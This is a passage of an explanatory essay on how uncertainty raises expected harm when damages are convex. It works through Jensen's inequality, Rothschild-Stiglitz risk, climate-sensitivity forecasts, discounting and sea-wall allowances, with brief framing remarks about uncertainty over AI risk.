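# When uncertainty raises expected harm: convex damages in climate change and AI

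## Averages, spread and the shape of a damage curve

A forecast usually gives a range of values, some more likely than others. Climate researchers have argued that the wider this range is for future warming, the more damage people should expect, even if the average stays the same. The argument rests on elementary probability theory and holds only for harm that grows faster and faster as the danger increases. Whether AI does harm of that kind is a newer and much less settled question.

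Suppose that in one forecast the planet will eventually warm by 3 °C for certain, and in another it has even odds of warming by 2 °C or 4 °C. Both forecasts average 3 °C, but their expected harm, such as lost harvests and flooded streets, may differ. The second forecast is worse news if the fourth degree of warming does more harm than the third.

In climate policy, uncertainty serves as an argument for doing less. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal its endangerment finding, the legal basis of its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles, it cited "uncertainties" in the science, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal*. But the agency later dropped its science-based rationale from the final rule, as Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) point out in *Eliminating the Foundation*. Uncertainty about AI is greater still. The second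 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may lock in measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) expects the basic disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course.

Uncertainty about where AI will lead is not a reason to expect it to be safe. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where such a radical technology will lead, and that predictions of human extinction should therefore not impress anyone very much. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander (2023) replied that this amounts to saying "we have no idea how it will go, so it'll be fine", which doesn't follow. It also doesn't follow that AI will go badly, and Alexander doesn't claim that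 it does. He puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and grants that things may well turn out fine. To conclude that more uncertainty means more harm on average, we also need a premise about how harm grows.

### The terms

Expected harm is the average of the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. If someone has a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise loses nothing, the expected loss is $100. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, because the actual loss will be either $1,000 or nothing, never $100.

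A damage function gives the size of the loss for each value of the uncertain quantity. For example, it might give the percentage of national income lost at each number of degrees of warming. Economists call the harm done by one more unit, here one more degree, the marginal damage. Most of what follows depends on whether marginal damage rises or falls as the quantity increases.

If every further step up adds at least as much harm as the step before, the function is convex. Car crashes are a familiar case: the energy of a moving car goes with the square of its speed, so the step from 60 to 70 miles an hour adds more energy than the step from 50 to 60. Drawn on a graph with harm on the vertical axis, a convex curve bends upward, like the right-hand side of a bowl. A concave function does the opposite, and every further step adds no more harm than the step before. A vase that falls two metres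 onto a stone floor is hardly more broken than one that falls a single metre. Between the two lies the straight line, or linear function, where each step adds exactly the same amount, as each hour does on a parking meter. (Because the definitions say "at least as much" and "no more", a straight line strictly counts as both convex and concave. It's the borderline case.)

The remaining term is "mean-preserving spread", a change that makes a probability distribution more dispersed while keeping its average the same. You can make one by replacing a value in the forecast with a gamble that has the same average. For example, replacing a certain 3 °C with a coin toss between 2 °C and 4 °C turns the first forecast in the puzzle into the second.

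Holding average warming fixed separates the effect of uncertainty from the effect of higher expected warming. If a new study widens the range of likely warming and also raises the average, expected damage may well rise, but part of that rise comes from the higher average. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, fix the mean for this reason. Fixing the most likely value instead would not separate the two effects, because estimates of warming have a long upper tail, and stretching that tail raises the average.

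### Annan's example

The climate scientist James Annan (2012), in *The costs of uncertainty*, worked the puzzle through with numbers. He was defending a blog post by a psychologist, Stephan Lewandowsky's *The Inescapable Implication of Uncertainty* (2012), which had made the same point with simulated forecasts. Annan's damage function is

cost = 0.284 × T²

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius and the cost is a percentage of GDP. He based it on DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. The scenario is deliberately crude. Carbon dioxide in the air doubles and then stays at that level, so the eventual warming is the same thing as the climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling.

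Start with the forecast that has no doubt in it. At 3 °C the cost is 0.284 × 9, or about 2.6% of GDP.

If warming is equally likely to be 2 °C or 4 °C, the loss is either 0.284 × 4, about 1.1%, or 0.284 × 16, about 4.5%. The average loss is 2.8%, which is more than the 2.6% loss at 3 °C, although the average warming is the same. This is because going from 3 °C up to 4 °C adds about 2.0 percentage points of loss, while going from 3 °C down to 2 °C saves only about 1.4.

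Annan then widened the gap. With a 50-50 chance of 1 °C or 5 °C, the costs are 0.3% and 7.1%, and the expected cost is 3.7%. With a 50-50 chance of 0 °C or 6 °C, the costs are zero and 10.2%, and the expected cost is 5.1%. This last forecast gives an even chance that doubling carbon dioxide does no damage, yet its expected cost is twice that of a certain 3 °C.

Compared with the certain case, the three gambles add about 0.28, 1.14 and 2.56 percentage points to the expected cost. These increases are 0.284 times 1, 4 and 9, so they grow with the square of the distance between each outcome and the average. Uncertainty of one degree either way raises the expected cost by a ninth, while uncertainty of three degrees doubles it. Economists may well dispute the 0.284, but using another positive number would not change the ranking of the forecasts, because it would scale every cost by the same factor.

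"Convex" and "concave" are easy to mix up. Annan first wrote that the cost of warming was concave, and corrected the post after a reader pointed out the mistake.

Another reader raised a better objection, that it matters where the curve's lowest point is. If the cost were 0.284 × T × (T − 10), the curve would still be convex, but its lowest point would be at 5 °C, where warming brings a gain of 7.1% of GDP. The lowest point does matter for whether to welcome warming, and on this curve people should welcome 5 °C of it. Annan replied that uncertainty around that value would still make the expected result worse. The gain is about 6.8% at both 4 °C and 6 °C, so a planner who faces even odds of the two expects a gain of 6.8%, compared with 7.1% if 5 °C were certain. The difference is again 0.284 percentage points. A cost curve can be convex whether warming is good or bad overall.

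### The same forecasts on other curves

All of these sums used a damage curve that bends upward. To test how much the results depend on that shape, we can keep Annan's four forecasts and change only the damage function. The straight line is cost = 0.852 × T and the concave curve is cost = 1.476 × √T, where T is the warming in °C. Both match the original curve's cost of 2.6% at 3 °C. No economist has proposed the concave curve for the climate; it is included to show the effect of a curve that bends downward.

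| Forecast (average 3 °C in every row) | Convex: 0.284 × T² | Linear: 0.852 × T | Concave: 1.476 × √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C for certain | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 °C or 4 °C, even odds | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 °C or 5 °C, even odds | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 0 °C or 6 °C, even odds | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

*Expected cost in percent of GDP.*

With a linear damage function, widening the range of possible warming around the same average doesn't change expected damage. Every degree costs 0.852% of GDP, so smaller losses in cooler outcomes exactly offset larger losses in hotter ones, however wide the range. A planner who accepts this function can therefore calculate expected damage from the average warming alone.

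On the concave curve, expected harm falls as uncertainty grows. The first degree of warming does well over half the harm that three degrees do, and each later degree does less than the one before it. A chance of no warming therefore lowers expected harm by more than an equal chance of 6 °C raises it, because 3 °C already does most of the harm that 6 °C would. A planner who trusted this curve and cared only about average harm would choose the most uncertain forecast in the table over the certain one.

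The answer to the puzzle therefore depends on the shape of the damage function. The forecasts in each row are the same across the columns, but the effect of uncertainty changes from "worse" to "no difference" to "better". Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages, extends the result in the convex column from coin tosses to forecasts of any shape.

This argument depends on which quantity is uncertain. A critic whose objection reached Annan secondhand called his claim mathematically false, because the average of a set of possible costs can vary independently of their spread. That is correct about costs, but Annan replied that he meant the spread of possible warming. When a convex damage function links warming to cost, greater uncertainty about the warming raises the average cost.

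### What uncertainty changes

Many people misread "more uncertainty means more expected damage" as a claim that ignorance makes the planet warmer. The writer Ben Pile read it that way in an attack on Lewandowsky, which the climatologist Judith Curry (2012) quoted at length on her blog. "The condition of uncertainty has no bearing on things," Pile wrote. A gambler's ignorance of how a die will land doesn't affect how it lands, and Pile thought Lewandowsky had to be claiming otherwise.

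Pile is right about the die. Scientists' uncertainty about climate sensitivity does not change its actual value. Lewandowsky worded his argument poorly when he told readers that "greater uncertainty means you'll pay more" for the damage, which sounds like a prediction about the actual bill. Greater uncertainty changes the average loss that a decision-maker should plan for, given what he or she knows, and the argument does not require the bill itself to change.

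Pile's die can show the difference. Suppose a player must pay, in dollars, the square of the number rolled. The numbers on a die average 3.5, so a careless player might expect to owe 3.5 squared, or $12.25. But the possible debts are $1, $4, $9, $16, $25 and $36, which average about $15.17. Now suppose the die has been thrown and hidden under a cup, so the result is fixed but nobody knows it. If someone offers to take over the debt for $14, the careless player refuses because $14 is more than he expects to owe. A player who averaged the six debts accepts because it is less than $15.17.

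The cup example also answers an objection from a commenter under Annan's post, who wrote that there is no "distribution" of climate sensitivities in the world, only one true figure that nobody knows, and that by Lewandowsky's logic, thinking about the world would change it. There is only one true number under the cup, too. Annan agreed that the argument needs a Bayesian reading of probability, in which a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a possibility, and he saw no difficulty in that. People who have to decide before the true figure is known have only such probabilities to guide them.

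He had also said in the post itself that the loss will never be 2.8%. It will be 1.1% if the sensitivity is 2 °C or 4.5% if it is 4 °C, and the 2.8% is only a planning figure. Using it avoids the common and natural mistake of taking the best estimate of the warming and looking up only the damage at that value. A planner who does this with the second forecast gets 2.6% and sets aside too little, on average, without making any error about the climate.

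Research does not by itself reduce expected damage. Suppose a planner who holds the 2-or-4 forecast pays for a study that will settle the matter. The result will be either 2 °C, with a loss of 1.1%, or 4 °C, with a loss of 4.5%. These are equally likely before the study is done, so the expected loss is still 2.8%. It does not fall to the 2.6% in the table, because that is the loss at 3 °C, which the planner has already ruled out. The expected loss falls only if people act on the result, such as by building the higher sea wall if the answer is 4 °C and saving the money if it's 2 °C.

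## What the theorem proves, and what "only if convex" means

Annan's calculations used two equally likely values around 3 °C. An actual forecast of warming has many possible values with unequal odds, and is already uncertain before a new study widens it. Extending the argument to such forecasts requires a 1906 theorem about averages and a 1970 definition of "more uncertain".

Johan Jensen, a Danish mathematician and engineer, found the theorem while generalising an older proof by the French mathematician Cauchy. Cauchy had shown that the geometric mean of several positive numbers never exceeds their ordinary average. He began with two numbers, then doubled to four, eight and so on. To cover the totals in between, he filled the missing places with the average of the numbers he had, so three numbers became four by adding their average. In *Sur les fonctions convexes et les inégalités entre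 les valeurs moyennes*, Jensen noticed that this method works for any function whose value halfway between two points is no more than the average of its values at those points. He called such functions convex. His condition amounts to the earlier one about successive steps.

Write D for the damage function, X for the uncertain quantity and E for the probability-weighted average. If D is convex over the range of X, then

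E[D(X)] ≥ D(E[X])

The left side is expected harm. The right side is the harm at the average value, which is the figure a planner gets by using only the best estimate.

The proof uses a straight line that touches the damage curve at the average value, m, with slope k. A convex curve never dips below such a line, so D(x) ≥ D(m) + k(x − m) at every x. Averaging both sides over the forecast gives E[D(X)] ≥ D(m), because x − m averages to zero.

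On Annan's curve, for example, the line that touches the curve at 3 °C is at 0.85% of GDP at 2 °C and 4.26% at 4 °C, which average to the curve's 2.56% at 3 °C. The curve is 0.284 percentage points above the line at both 2 °C and 4 °C, so a forecast that gives those two temperatures equal chances has an expected cost 0.284 points higher than a certain 3 °C.

If the curve is a straight line over the whole forecast range, the two sides are equal. If it bends upward throughout and X is uncertain, the left side is strictly larger. The theorem also requires both averages to be finite, as Lewandowsky and colleagues note when they state it.

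### A definition of "more uncertain"

Jensen's inequality compares an uncertain forecast with a certain one. Climate scientists have never had a certain one, so the useful comparison is between an uncertain forecast and a more uncertain one. The economists Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, worked out what "more uncertain" should mean. In their definition, Y is riskier than X if

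Y = X + Z, with E[Z | X] = 0 at every value of X

Here Z is added noise, and the equals sign means only that the two sides have the same probability distribution. This is the precise definition of a mean-preserving spread.

The noise has to average zero at every value of X, not just overall. Suppose warming, X, will be 2 °C or 4 °C with even odds, and Z adds 1 °C when X is 2 °C and subtracts 1 °C when X is 4 °C. Z averages zero overall, but Y is 3 °C either way, so adding Z has removed all the uncertainty.

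With the definition in place, the main result takes two steps. Pick any value x that X might take. Given that value, Y is a gamble with average x, so by Jensen's inequality

E[D(x + Z) | X = x] ≥ D(x)

Averaging over all values of x then gives E[D(Y)] ≥ E[D(X)]. So if damages are convex, every mean-preserving spread raises expected harm or leaves it unchanged, whatever the original forecast.

Annan's 1-or-5 forecast, for instance, is a spread of his 2-or-4 forecast. We can construct it by replacing the 2 with a gamble that gives 1 three times in four and 5 otherwise, and the 4 with a gamble that gives 5 three times in four and 1 otherwise. The gambles average 2 and 4, and 1 and 5 are equally likely overall. So the 1-or-5 forecast has at least as much expected harm on every convex curve, not only Annan's.

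A mean-preserving spread can raise expected harm without changing the hottest outcomes in the forecast. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lowered the bottom of its likely range for climate sensitivity from 2 °C to 1.5 °C and left the top at 4.5 °C, which looks like good news. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty*, modelled the change as a mean-preserving spread. Their "before" forecast gives 3 °C a 66% chance and divides the rest among four values from 1.4 °C to 6.25 °C. Their "after" forecast replaces the 3 °C outcome with a gamble that still averages 3 °C: about a 6% chance of 0.9 °C, a 9% chance of 1.4 °C and an 85% chance of 3.32 °C.

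Adding cooler outcomes while keeping the average the same requires making the middle of the distribution slightly hotter, though no probability moves into the upper tail. On Annan's curve, expected damage rises from 3.09% of GDP to 3.20%. Freeman and colleagues also tried a milder version in which the most likely value rises only to 3.25 °C, so average warming falls from 3.12 °C to 3.08 °C. Expected damage on Annan's curve is then 3.13%, still slightly above the original 3.09%. The IPCC didn't publish a mean, so we can't tell which version is closer to its view.

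### Equivalent definitions

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that two other natural definitions of greater risk are equivalent to the definition by added noise.

By one definition, Y is riskier than X if everyone who dislikes risk likes X at least as much as Y. Economists model such a person with a concave utility function. Turning that function upside down gives a convex damage function, so in terms of harm, Y is riskier than X if its expected harm is at least as great under every convex damage function.

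The other is based on the tails. Y is riskier if X can be turned into Y by repeatedly moving probability outward from the middle, in both directions, while keeping the average fixed. Rothschild and Stiglitz turned this into a condition on areas under the two distributions, which gives a practical test. For any threshold, say 4 °C, the average overshoot is the average amount by which outcomes exceed it, counting any outcome below it as zero. Y is a mean-preserving spread of X if the two have equal averages and Y's average overshoot is at least as large as X's at every threshold. The test works because any convex curve can be approximated as closely as we like by adding a straight line to enough "overshoot" functions, each of which is flat up to its threshold and rises steadily after it.

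The original proof had a mistake. Rothschild and Stiglitz moved probability among four points at a time, and later economists found pairs of distributions that no finite series of such moves can connect. Moves among three points, one in the middle and one on either side, can connect these pairs, and *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) gives a simple method for finding them. The mistake does not affect the step from added noise to greater expected harm, which needs only Jensen's inequality. That step also doesn't need Rothschild and Stiglitz's restriction to quantities with a bounded range, as long as the averages are finite.

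### How much harm a spread adds

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the change but not its size. The size depends on the second derivative of the damage function, D″, which measures how fast marginal damage rises. If a small spread turns a certain value m into a gamble with variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean), then

extra harm ≈ ½ × D″(m) × σ²

This is exact for a quadratic curve. Annan's curve has a second derivative of 0.568 everywhere, and half of that is the 0.284 that multiplied the squared distances in his three gambles. If the forecast was already uncertain, the added variance replaces σ². In the IPCC example the variance rose by about 0.39, and 0.284 × 0.39 gives the rise of 0.11 points.

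On other curves the formula is only an approximation. *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (Mishra, 2026) gives a limit on the error, which is one sixth of the largest third derivative (ignoring its sign) times the average cubed distance from the mean. Suppose that harm is T³ in arbitrary units, and that warming has a three-in-four chance of being 2 °C and a one-in-four chance of being 6 °C, instead of being 3 °C for certain. The variance is 3, so the formula gives an extra harm of 27. The true figure is 33, so the error is 6, which is within the limit of 7.5. The formula gives too low a figure because it uses only the bend at 3 °C, and the curve bends more sharply at 6 °C.

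The shortfall can be worse for a long-tailed forecast on an exponential curve. In an example from Liao and Berg's *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (2017), the true gap is 0.351, but the small-spread formula gives only 0.206. Liao and Berg's own method gives a lower bound of 0.176 on the gap but no upper bound.

The formula also makes it look as if variance were all there is to uncertainty. That is true only for quadratic curves, as Rothschild and Stiglitz showed. On any other convex curve it is possible to find two forecasts with the same mean where the one with the *lower* variance has the higher expected harm. Freeman and colleagues constructed such a pair for climate sensitivity:

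| Forecast (average 3 °C) | Possible warming and its probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| More variable | 0.72 °C (33.1%), 3.94 °C (63.8%), 8 °C (3.2%) | 1.75 °C |
| Less variable | 2.46 °C (88.3%), 6.59 °C (7.7%), 8 °C (4.0%) | 1.5 °C |

If damage grows with the square of warming, the more variable forecast has about 7% more expected damage, but if it grows with the fourth power, the less variable forecast has about 21% more. Because both curves are convex, this reversal rules out either forecast being a mean-preserving spread of the other. The overshoot test also rules it out, because the more variable forecast has the greater average overshoot above 2 °C, but the less variable one has twice as much above 6 °C. Much of the more variable forecast's variance comes from a one-in-three chance of hardly any warming, and differences at low levels of warming have little effect on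 expected damage when the damage curve is steep.

Lewandowsky and colleagues therefore put the point too broadly when they write that more variance in the input raises the average output of any convex function. The claim does hold for their own forecasts, which are lognormal distributions (lopsided, with a long upper tail) that share the same mean. Multiplying X by an independent lognormal factor that averages 1 turns a narrower distribution into a wider one. Whatever the value of X, the resulting change averages zero, as Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition requires. Variance is also a reliable guide when two forecasts have the same shape and differ only by a shift and a uniform stretch.

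### The converse

"Uncertainty raises expected harm only if damages are convex" has a true reading and a false one. The true reading is that *every* mean-preserving spread within a range raises expected harm or leaves it unchanged if, and only if, the damage function is convex over that range. Rothschild and Stiglitz stated the mirror image of this result for concave utility.

The "if" half is the result proved above. For the "only if" half, suppose the curve is not convex. Then there are values a and b, with some c between them, where the curve at c is above the straight line joining its points at a and b. A gamble between a and b that averages c has an expected harm equal to the height of the line at c. This is less than D(c), the harm from a certain c, so at least one spread lowers expected harm.

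"Only if convex" is false as a claim about a single spread, because a particular widening of the forecast can raise expected harm even when the damage curve isn't convex. One such curve has losses of 0, 3, 4 and 12 at the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, with straight lines in between. The losses rise by 3, then 1, then 8. The curve isn't convex because the second rise is smaller than the first.

If the value was certain to be 1 and is now equally likely to be 0 or 2, the expected loss falls from 3 to 2. But if it was certain to be 1.5 and is now equally likely to be 0 or 3, the expected loss rises from 3.5 to 6.

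Even from the same starting point, the effect can change direction as the uncertainty grows. A certain outcome of 1 has a loss of 3. An even chance of 0 or 2 lowers the expected loss to 2. A wider forecast, with a two-in-three chance of 0 and a one-in-three chance of 3, still averages 1 but raises the expected loss to 4. Rothschild and Stiglitz noted that such a reversal is possible on any differentiable curve that is neither convex nor concave.

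Mishra gives a formula that makes the reversal easier to understand:

extra harm = ½ ∫ D″(t) × (E|X − t| − |m − t|) dt

The bracket is the average distance from t to the possible outcomes minus the distance from t to their mean, m. It is never negative, and it is zero for any t outside the range of outcomes. So the extra harm is the curvature of the damage function, added up across that range with weights that can't be negative. Upward bends add to the total and downward bends subtract from it, so the total can be positive or negative.

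The example curve bends only at 1, where its slope drops by 2 (from 3 to 1), and at 2, where its slope rises by 7 (from 1 to 8). The formula is for smooth curves, but the jump in slope at a corner can be used in place of the curvature there. The gamble between 0 and 2 puts a weight of ½ on the downward bend and none on the upward bend, because no outcome lies beyond 2. Expected loss therefore changes by ½ × (−2), or −1. The even gamble between 0 and 3 puts a weight of ½ on both bends, so the change is ½ × (−2 + 7), or +2.5.

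A planner with one particular forecast often doesn't need the whole curve to be convex. The proof of Jensen's inequality used only the fact that the curve stays on or above some straight line through its point at the average. If that holds at m, replacing a certain outcome of m with any spread of outcomes that averages m raises expected harm or leaves it unchanged, whatever the curve's shape elsewhere. The example curve passes this test at 2, where a line with slope 3 stays below the rest of the curve. It fails at 1, because a line through that point would need a slope of at least 3 to stay below the curve on the left and at most 1 to stay below it on the right. Liao and Berg build their bounds from the same comparison between the curve and its tangent at the mean. So for damage curves that level off or jump at a threshold, the effect of uncertainty depends heavily on where the forecast sits.

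### Fixing the median or the mode instead

The mean stays fixed in all of these results. But when a long-tailed forecast widens around its mode (the most likely value) or its median (the value with even odds on either side), the mean rises.

For a lognormal distribution the size of the push is easy to work out. Let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm of warming. Then

mean = median × exp(s²/2)

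In the simulations of Lewandowsky and colleagues, s rises from 0.17 in the most confident forecast to 0.73 in the least confident, with the mean held at 3 °C. If the median is held at 3 °C instead, the mean rises from about 3.04 °C to 3.92 °C. Expected damage then rises by about 29% even if damage is proportional to warming. All of that increase comes from the higher mean, because a proportional damage function has no curvature.

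The next table applies the same widening to the linear, convex and concave curves that all cost 2.6% of GDP at 3 °C.

| Held at 3 °C | Mean warming (°C) | Linear: 0.852 × T | Convex: 0.284 × T² | Concave: 1.476 × √T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 → 3.00 | 2.56 → 2.56 | 2.63 → 4.36 | 2.55 → 2.39 |
| Median | 3.04 → 3.92 | 2.59 → 3.34 | 2.71 → 7.42 | 2.57 → 2.73 |
| Mode | 3.13 → 6.67 | 2.67 → 5.68 | 2.87 → 21.54 | 2.60 → 3.57 |

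*Expected cost in percent of GDP as s rises from 0.17 to 0.73.*

With the mean fixed, the three curves behave as the theorem requires. With the median or the mode fixed, expected damage rises on all three, including the concave one. So an analyst who held the median at 3 °C and saw expected damage rise could not tell from that whether the damage function was convex.

Expected damage on the quadratic curve equals the damage at the mean plus 0.284 times the variance, so the effects of a higher mean and a wider spread can be separated exactly. With the median fixed, expected damage rises by 4.7 points, about 1.7 from the higher mean and 3.0 from the wider spread.

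Holding the mean of a lognormal forecast at 3 °C while s rises from 0.17 to 0.73 lowers the median from 2.96 °C to 2.30 °C. Lewandowsky and colleagues call their approach conservative because no measure of the centre rises as the forecast widens. Real evidence may not leave the mean fixed. If a new study lengthens only the upper tail, it moves probability only towards hotter outcomes, so expected damage rises on any curve that goes up with warming, convex or not.

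## The climate argument that more uncertainty means more expected damage

Lewandowsky's 2012 blog posts grew into a pair of journal articles. In the first, Lewandowsky and colleagues looked for a conclusion about uncertainty that people could accept whatever their views on risk, ethics or the value of the future. They rejected cost-benefit analysis because its results depend heavily on the rate the analyst picks for discounting future losses. They also rejected the precautionary principle, which holds that people should act against a possible harm even while its size is uncertain. It gives no guidance when the precaution is also dangerous, as when a country builds nuclear plants to cut its emissions. They settled for an ordinal result, which ranks one quantity above another without giving a figure.

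The argument's premises are that carbon dioxide doubles, as in Annan's scenario, that the forecast of climate sensitivity widens while its mean stays at 3 °C, and that damage is a convex function of warming. By Jensen's inequality, the wider forecast then means greater expected damage.

They rely on the agreement of economic models for the third premise. In one of Nordhaus's curves, for example, damage as a fraction of world GDP is −0.0045T + 0.0035T², or 1.8% at 3 °C of warming. Damage is lowest at 0.64 °C, and the world had already warmed by about 0.8 °C when they wrote, so all further warming does harm on this curve.

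They illustrated the argument with their simulated lognormal forecasts, drawing 10,000 values from each. As the standard deviation went from 0.5 °C to 2.5 °C, the chance of more than 5 °C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%, and the chance of more than 7 °C rose from zero to 6.8%. With damage equal to T² in arbitrary units, mean damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83, an increase of 60%. (The exact figures are 9.25 and 15.25. The second sample happened to come out slightly cooler and narrower than the distribution behind it.)

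The same widening raised the chance of less than 2 °C, which many people regard as safe, from 0.9% to 42.5%. Those odds don't justify ignoring the upper tail, a possibility Lewandowsky and colleagues raise, because each extra degree does more damage than the last. In the widest forecast, outcomes above 5 °C have a one-in-seven chance but contribute about 65% of expected damage, while outcomes below 2 °C contribute only about 5%.

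More uncertainty raises average damage, but it doesn't make every bad outcome more likely. The chance of more than 3 °C of warming falls from 46% to 37%. In one of the blog posts that Curry excerpted, Lewandowsky had written that "things are more likely to be worse, rather than better, than expected". That is true if "expected" refers to the most likely value, as Vinny Burgoo, a commenter under Annan's post, understood it, but false if it refers to the mean. In the widest forecast, warming is below the mean nearly two times out of three, yet expected damage is higher because the remaining outcomes do so much damage.

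### Can discounting reverse the result?

Much of the damage from warming lies far in the future, and discounting can reduce its present value to almost nothing. A loss of $1 million in 300 years is worth about $50,000 today at a discount rate of 1% a year, and less than 50 cents at 5%. Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that no discount rate can overturn their conclusion, because a more sensitive climate warms faster, so the greater damage also arrives sooner. For example, $100 million of damage now outweighs $80 million of damage later at any discount rate.

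This proves that a high sensitivity causes more discounted damage than a low one at any discount rate. But applying Jensen's inequality requires discounted damage to rise *faster and faster* with sensitivity, and it may not, because, as they say in a footnote, a more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature. Burgoo raised this problem in the comments on *The costs of uncertainty*. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), who defend the uncertainty argument, also grant in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* that discounting may make the upper tail less severe.

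A very simple climate model can show how much this matters. Suppose that carbon dioxide doubles overnight and that the ocean warms as a single well-mixed layer. After t years the warming is

T = S × (1 − e^(−kt/S))

where S is the sensitivity and k is the initial rate of warming, here 0.1 °C a year. That initial rate is the same for every sensitivity, and the differences appear only later. The table uses Annan's damage curve to compare a sensitivity of 3 °C for certain with even odds of 2 °C or 4 °C.

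| Years after doubling | Warming if S is 2, 3 or 4 °C | Damage if S is 3 °C for certain | Expected damage if S is 2 or 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.26, 1.46, 1.57 °C | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 1.84, 2.43, 2.85 °C | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 1.99, 2.89, 3.67 °C | 2.38 | 2.47 |
| Eventually | 2, 3, 4 °C | 2.56 | 2.84 |

*Damage in percent of GDP.*

For at least the first 50 years, the uncertain forecast has the lower expected damage. The two possible temperatures in year 50 average 2.34 °C, compared with 2.43 °C if the sensitivity is certain. A mean-preserving spread in sensitivity therefore doesn't preserve the mean temperature in a given year, and at first the lower mean outweighs the wider spread.

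Total damage over all future years, discounted at 1%, is about 4% higher under the uncertain forecast. At a 5% discount rate it is about 3% lower, and the two forecasts give equal damage at roughly 2.4%. (Losses measured as a share of GDP grow with the economy, so these rates are the discount rate minus the growth rate.) A real ocean has deep layers that would change these numbers, but the counterexample shows that the argument from faster warming doesn't establish that uncertainty raises expected damage at every discount rate.

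In a reply to another commenter, Annan suggested avoiding the problem by applying the argument directly to near-term warming. If we expect 0.2 °C a decade for the next three decades, but it might equally be 0.15 °C or 0.25 °C, that uncertainty raises the expected damage. If damage in each decade is a convex function of that decade's temperature, widening the temperature forecasts around the same means raises expected damage in every decade. Discounting multiplies each increase by a positive number, so the total rises at any discount rate.

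### Flood defences

Lewandowsky and colleagues also apply their reasoning to sea walls. If the sea is expected to rise by 0.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.36 m, a town would have to raise its dykes by about 1 m, twice the expected rise, to keep its flood risk where it is today. They say this result requires no auxiliary assumptions "such as the convexity of the economic damage function".

It's true that no economic cost enters the calculation. But there is a convex curve in it all the same, the one that links sea level to the number of floods. The method comes from one of the article's five authors, Hunter (2012), in *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise*. He starts from a formula that fits most records of extreme sea levels well. Over a given period, the average number of floods that top a wall of height z is

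N = e^((μ − z)/λ)

Here μ is the height that the water exceeds on average once in the period, and λ measures how much the local extremes vary. If the sea rises by h, μ also rises by h and the number of floods grows by a factor of e^(h/λ), which is exponential in h and therefore convex.

In Fremantle, Australia, λ is about 0.12 m. If the sea were sure to rise 0.5 m, the town would have about 65 times as many floods. If it were equally likely to rise 0.3 m or 0.7 m, the multiplier would be either 12 or about 340, averaging about 177. The average rise is the same in both cases, but the expected number of floods is almost three times as high in the second.

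To find the right height for the wall, let the forecast be a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation σ. The average of e^(h/λ) is then e^(Δ/λ + σ²/(2λ²)). Raising the wall by a divides the number of floods by e^(a/λ). The two effects cancel when

a = Δ + σ²/(2λ)

The first term is the average rise, and the second is the extra height needed because of uncertainty. For Fremantle, with the figures from the sea-wall example, the terms are 0.50 m and 0.54 m, which add up to the total of about 1 m. Sydney has a λ of only 0.06 m, so the same uncertainty adds 1.08 m and the wall must be raised by nearly 1.6 m.

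Hunter explains that the allowance exceeds the average rise because the flood curve is convex, meaning its second derivative is positive. If floods increased in a straight line with sea level, the allowance would equal the average rise however uncertain the forecast. The sea-wall case is therefore another application of Jensen's inequality, not an independent argument. It is well supported because Hunter estimated λ from 198 long tide-gauge records, although he had to assume that storm tides will vary around the higher sea level as much as they do now.

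The figure of 1 m is too high for a different reason. Its two inputs come from different forecasts. In Hunter's article, the standard deviation of 0.36 m belongs to a forecast with an average rise of 1 m, while the forecast with an average near 0.5 m has a standard deviation of only 0.17 m. When he uses each average with its own standard deviation, the allowance averages 0.69 m for a rise of 0.54 m, and 1.44 m for a rise of 1 m. Uncertainty then adds 26% or 44% to the height of the wall instead of doubling it.

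Hunter held the expected number of floods constant rather than the probability of at least one flood, because a probability can't go above 1 and so doesn't reflect the difference between one flood and ten. For example, suppose two futures are equally likely, one with a 10% chance of flooding and the other with a 90% chance. The overall chance is 50%, which in an unchanging climate corresponds to an average of 0.69 floods, but these two futures average 1.2.

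The Met Office now publishes "Hunter-style" allowances for the UK coast. *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* extends the method from a fixed rise by a single date to a continuing rise at an uncertain rate. It also allows for planners with different time horizons and tolerance for risk.

### The IPCC's changing range

We can test this with real forecasts by using the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity. Freeman and colleagues read the IPCC's 2013 change to that range as a mean-preserving spread and used the following distributions. The last row is their milder version.

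| Forecast | 0.90 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.75 °C | Middle value | 4.75 °C | 6.25 °C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | none | 7% | 10% | 66% at 3.00 °C | 13% | 4% | 3.12 °C |
| 2013, same mean | 4% | 13% | 10% | 56% at 3.32 °C | 13% | 4% | 3.12 °C |
| 2013, lower mean | 4% | 13% | 10% | 56% at 3.25 °C | 13% | 4% | 3.08 °C |

They measured how bad each forecast is by a planner's willingness to pay, the share of today's consumption that the planner would give up to prevent all climate damage at some future date. In their simplest case, the planner values each doubling of consumption equally, and warming destroys a fraction 1 − e^(−βT²) of consumption, where β sets how severe the damage is. The share w then satisfies

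ln(1 − w) = −c × E[T²]

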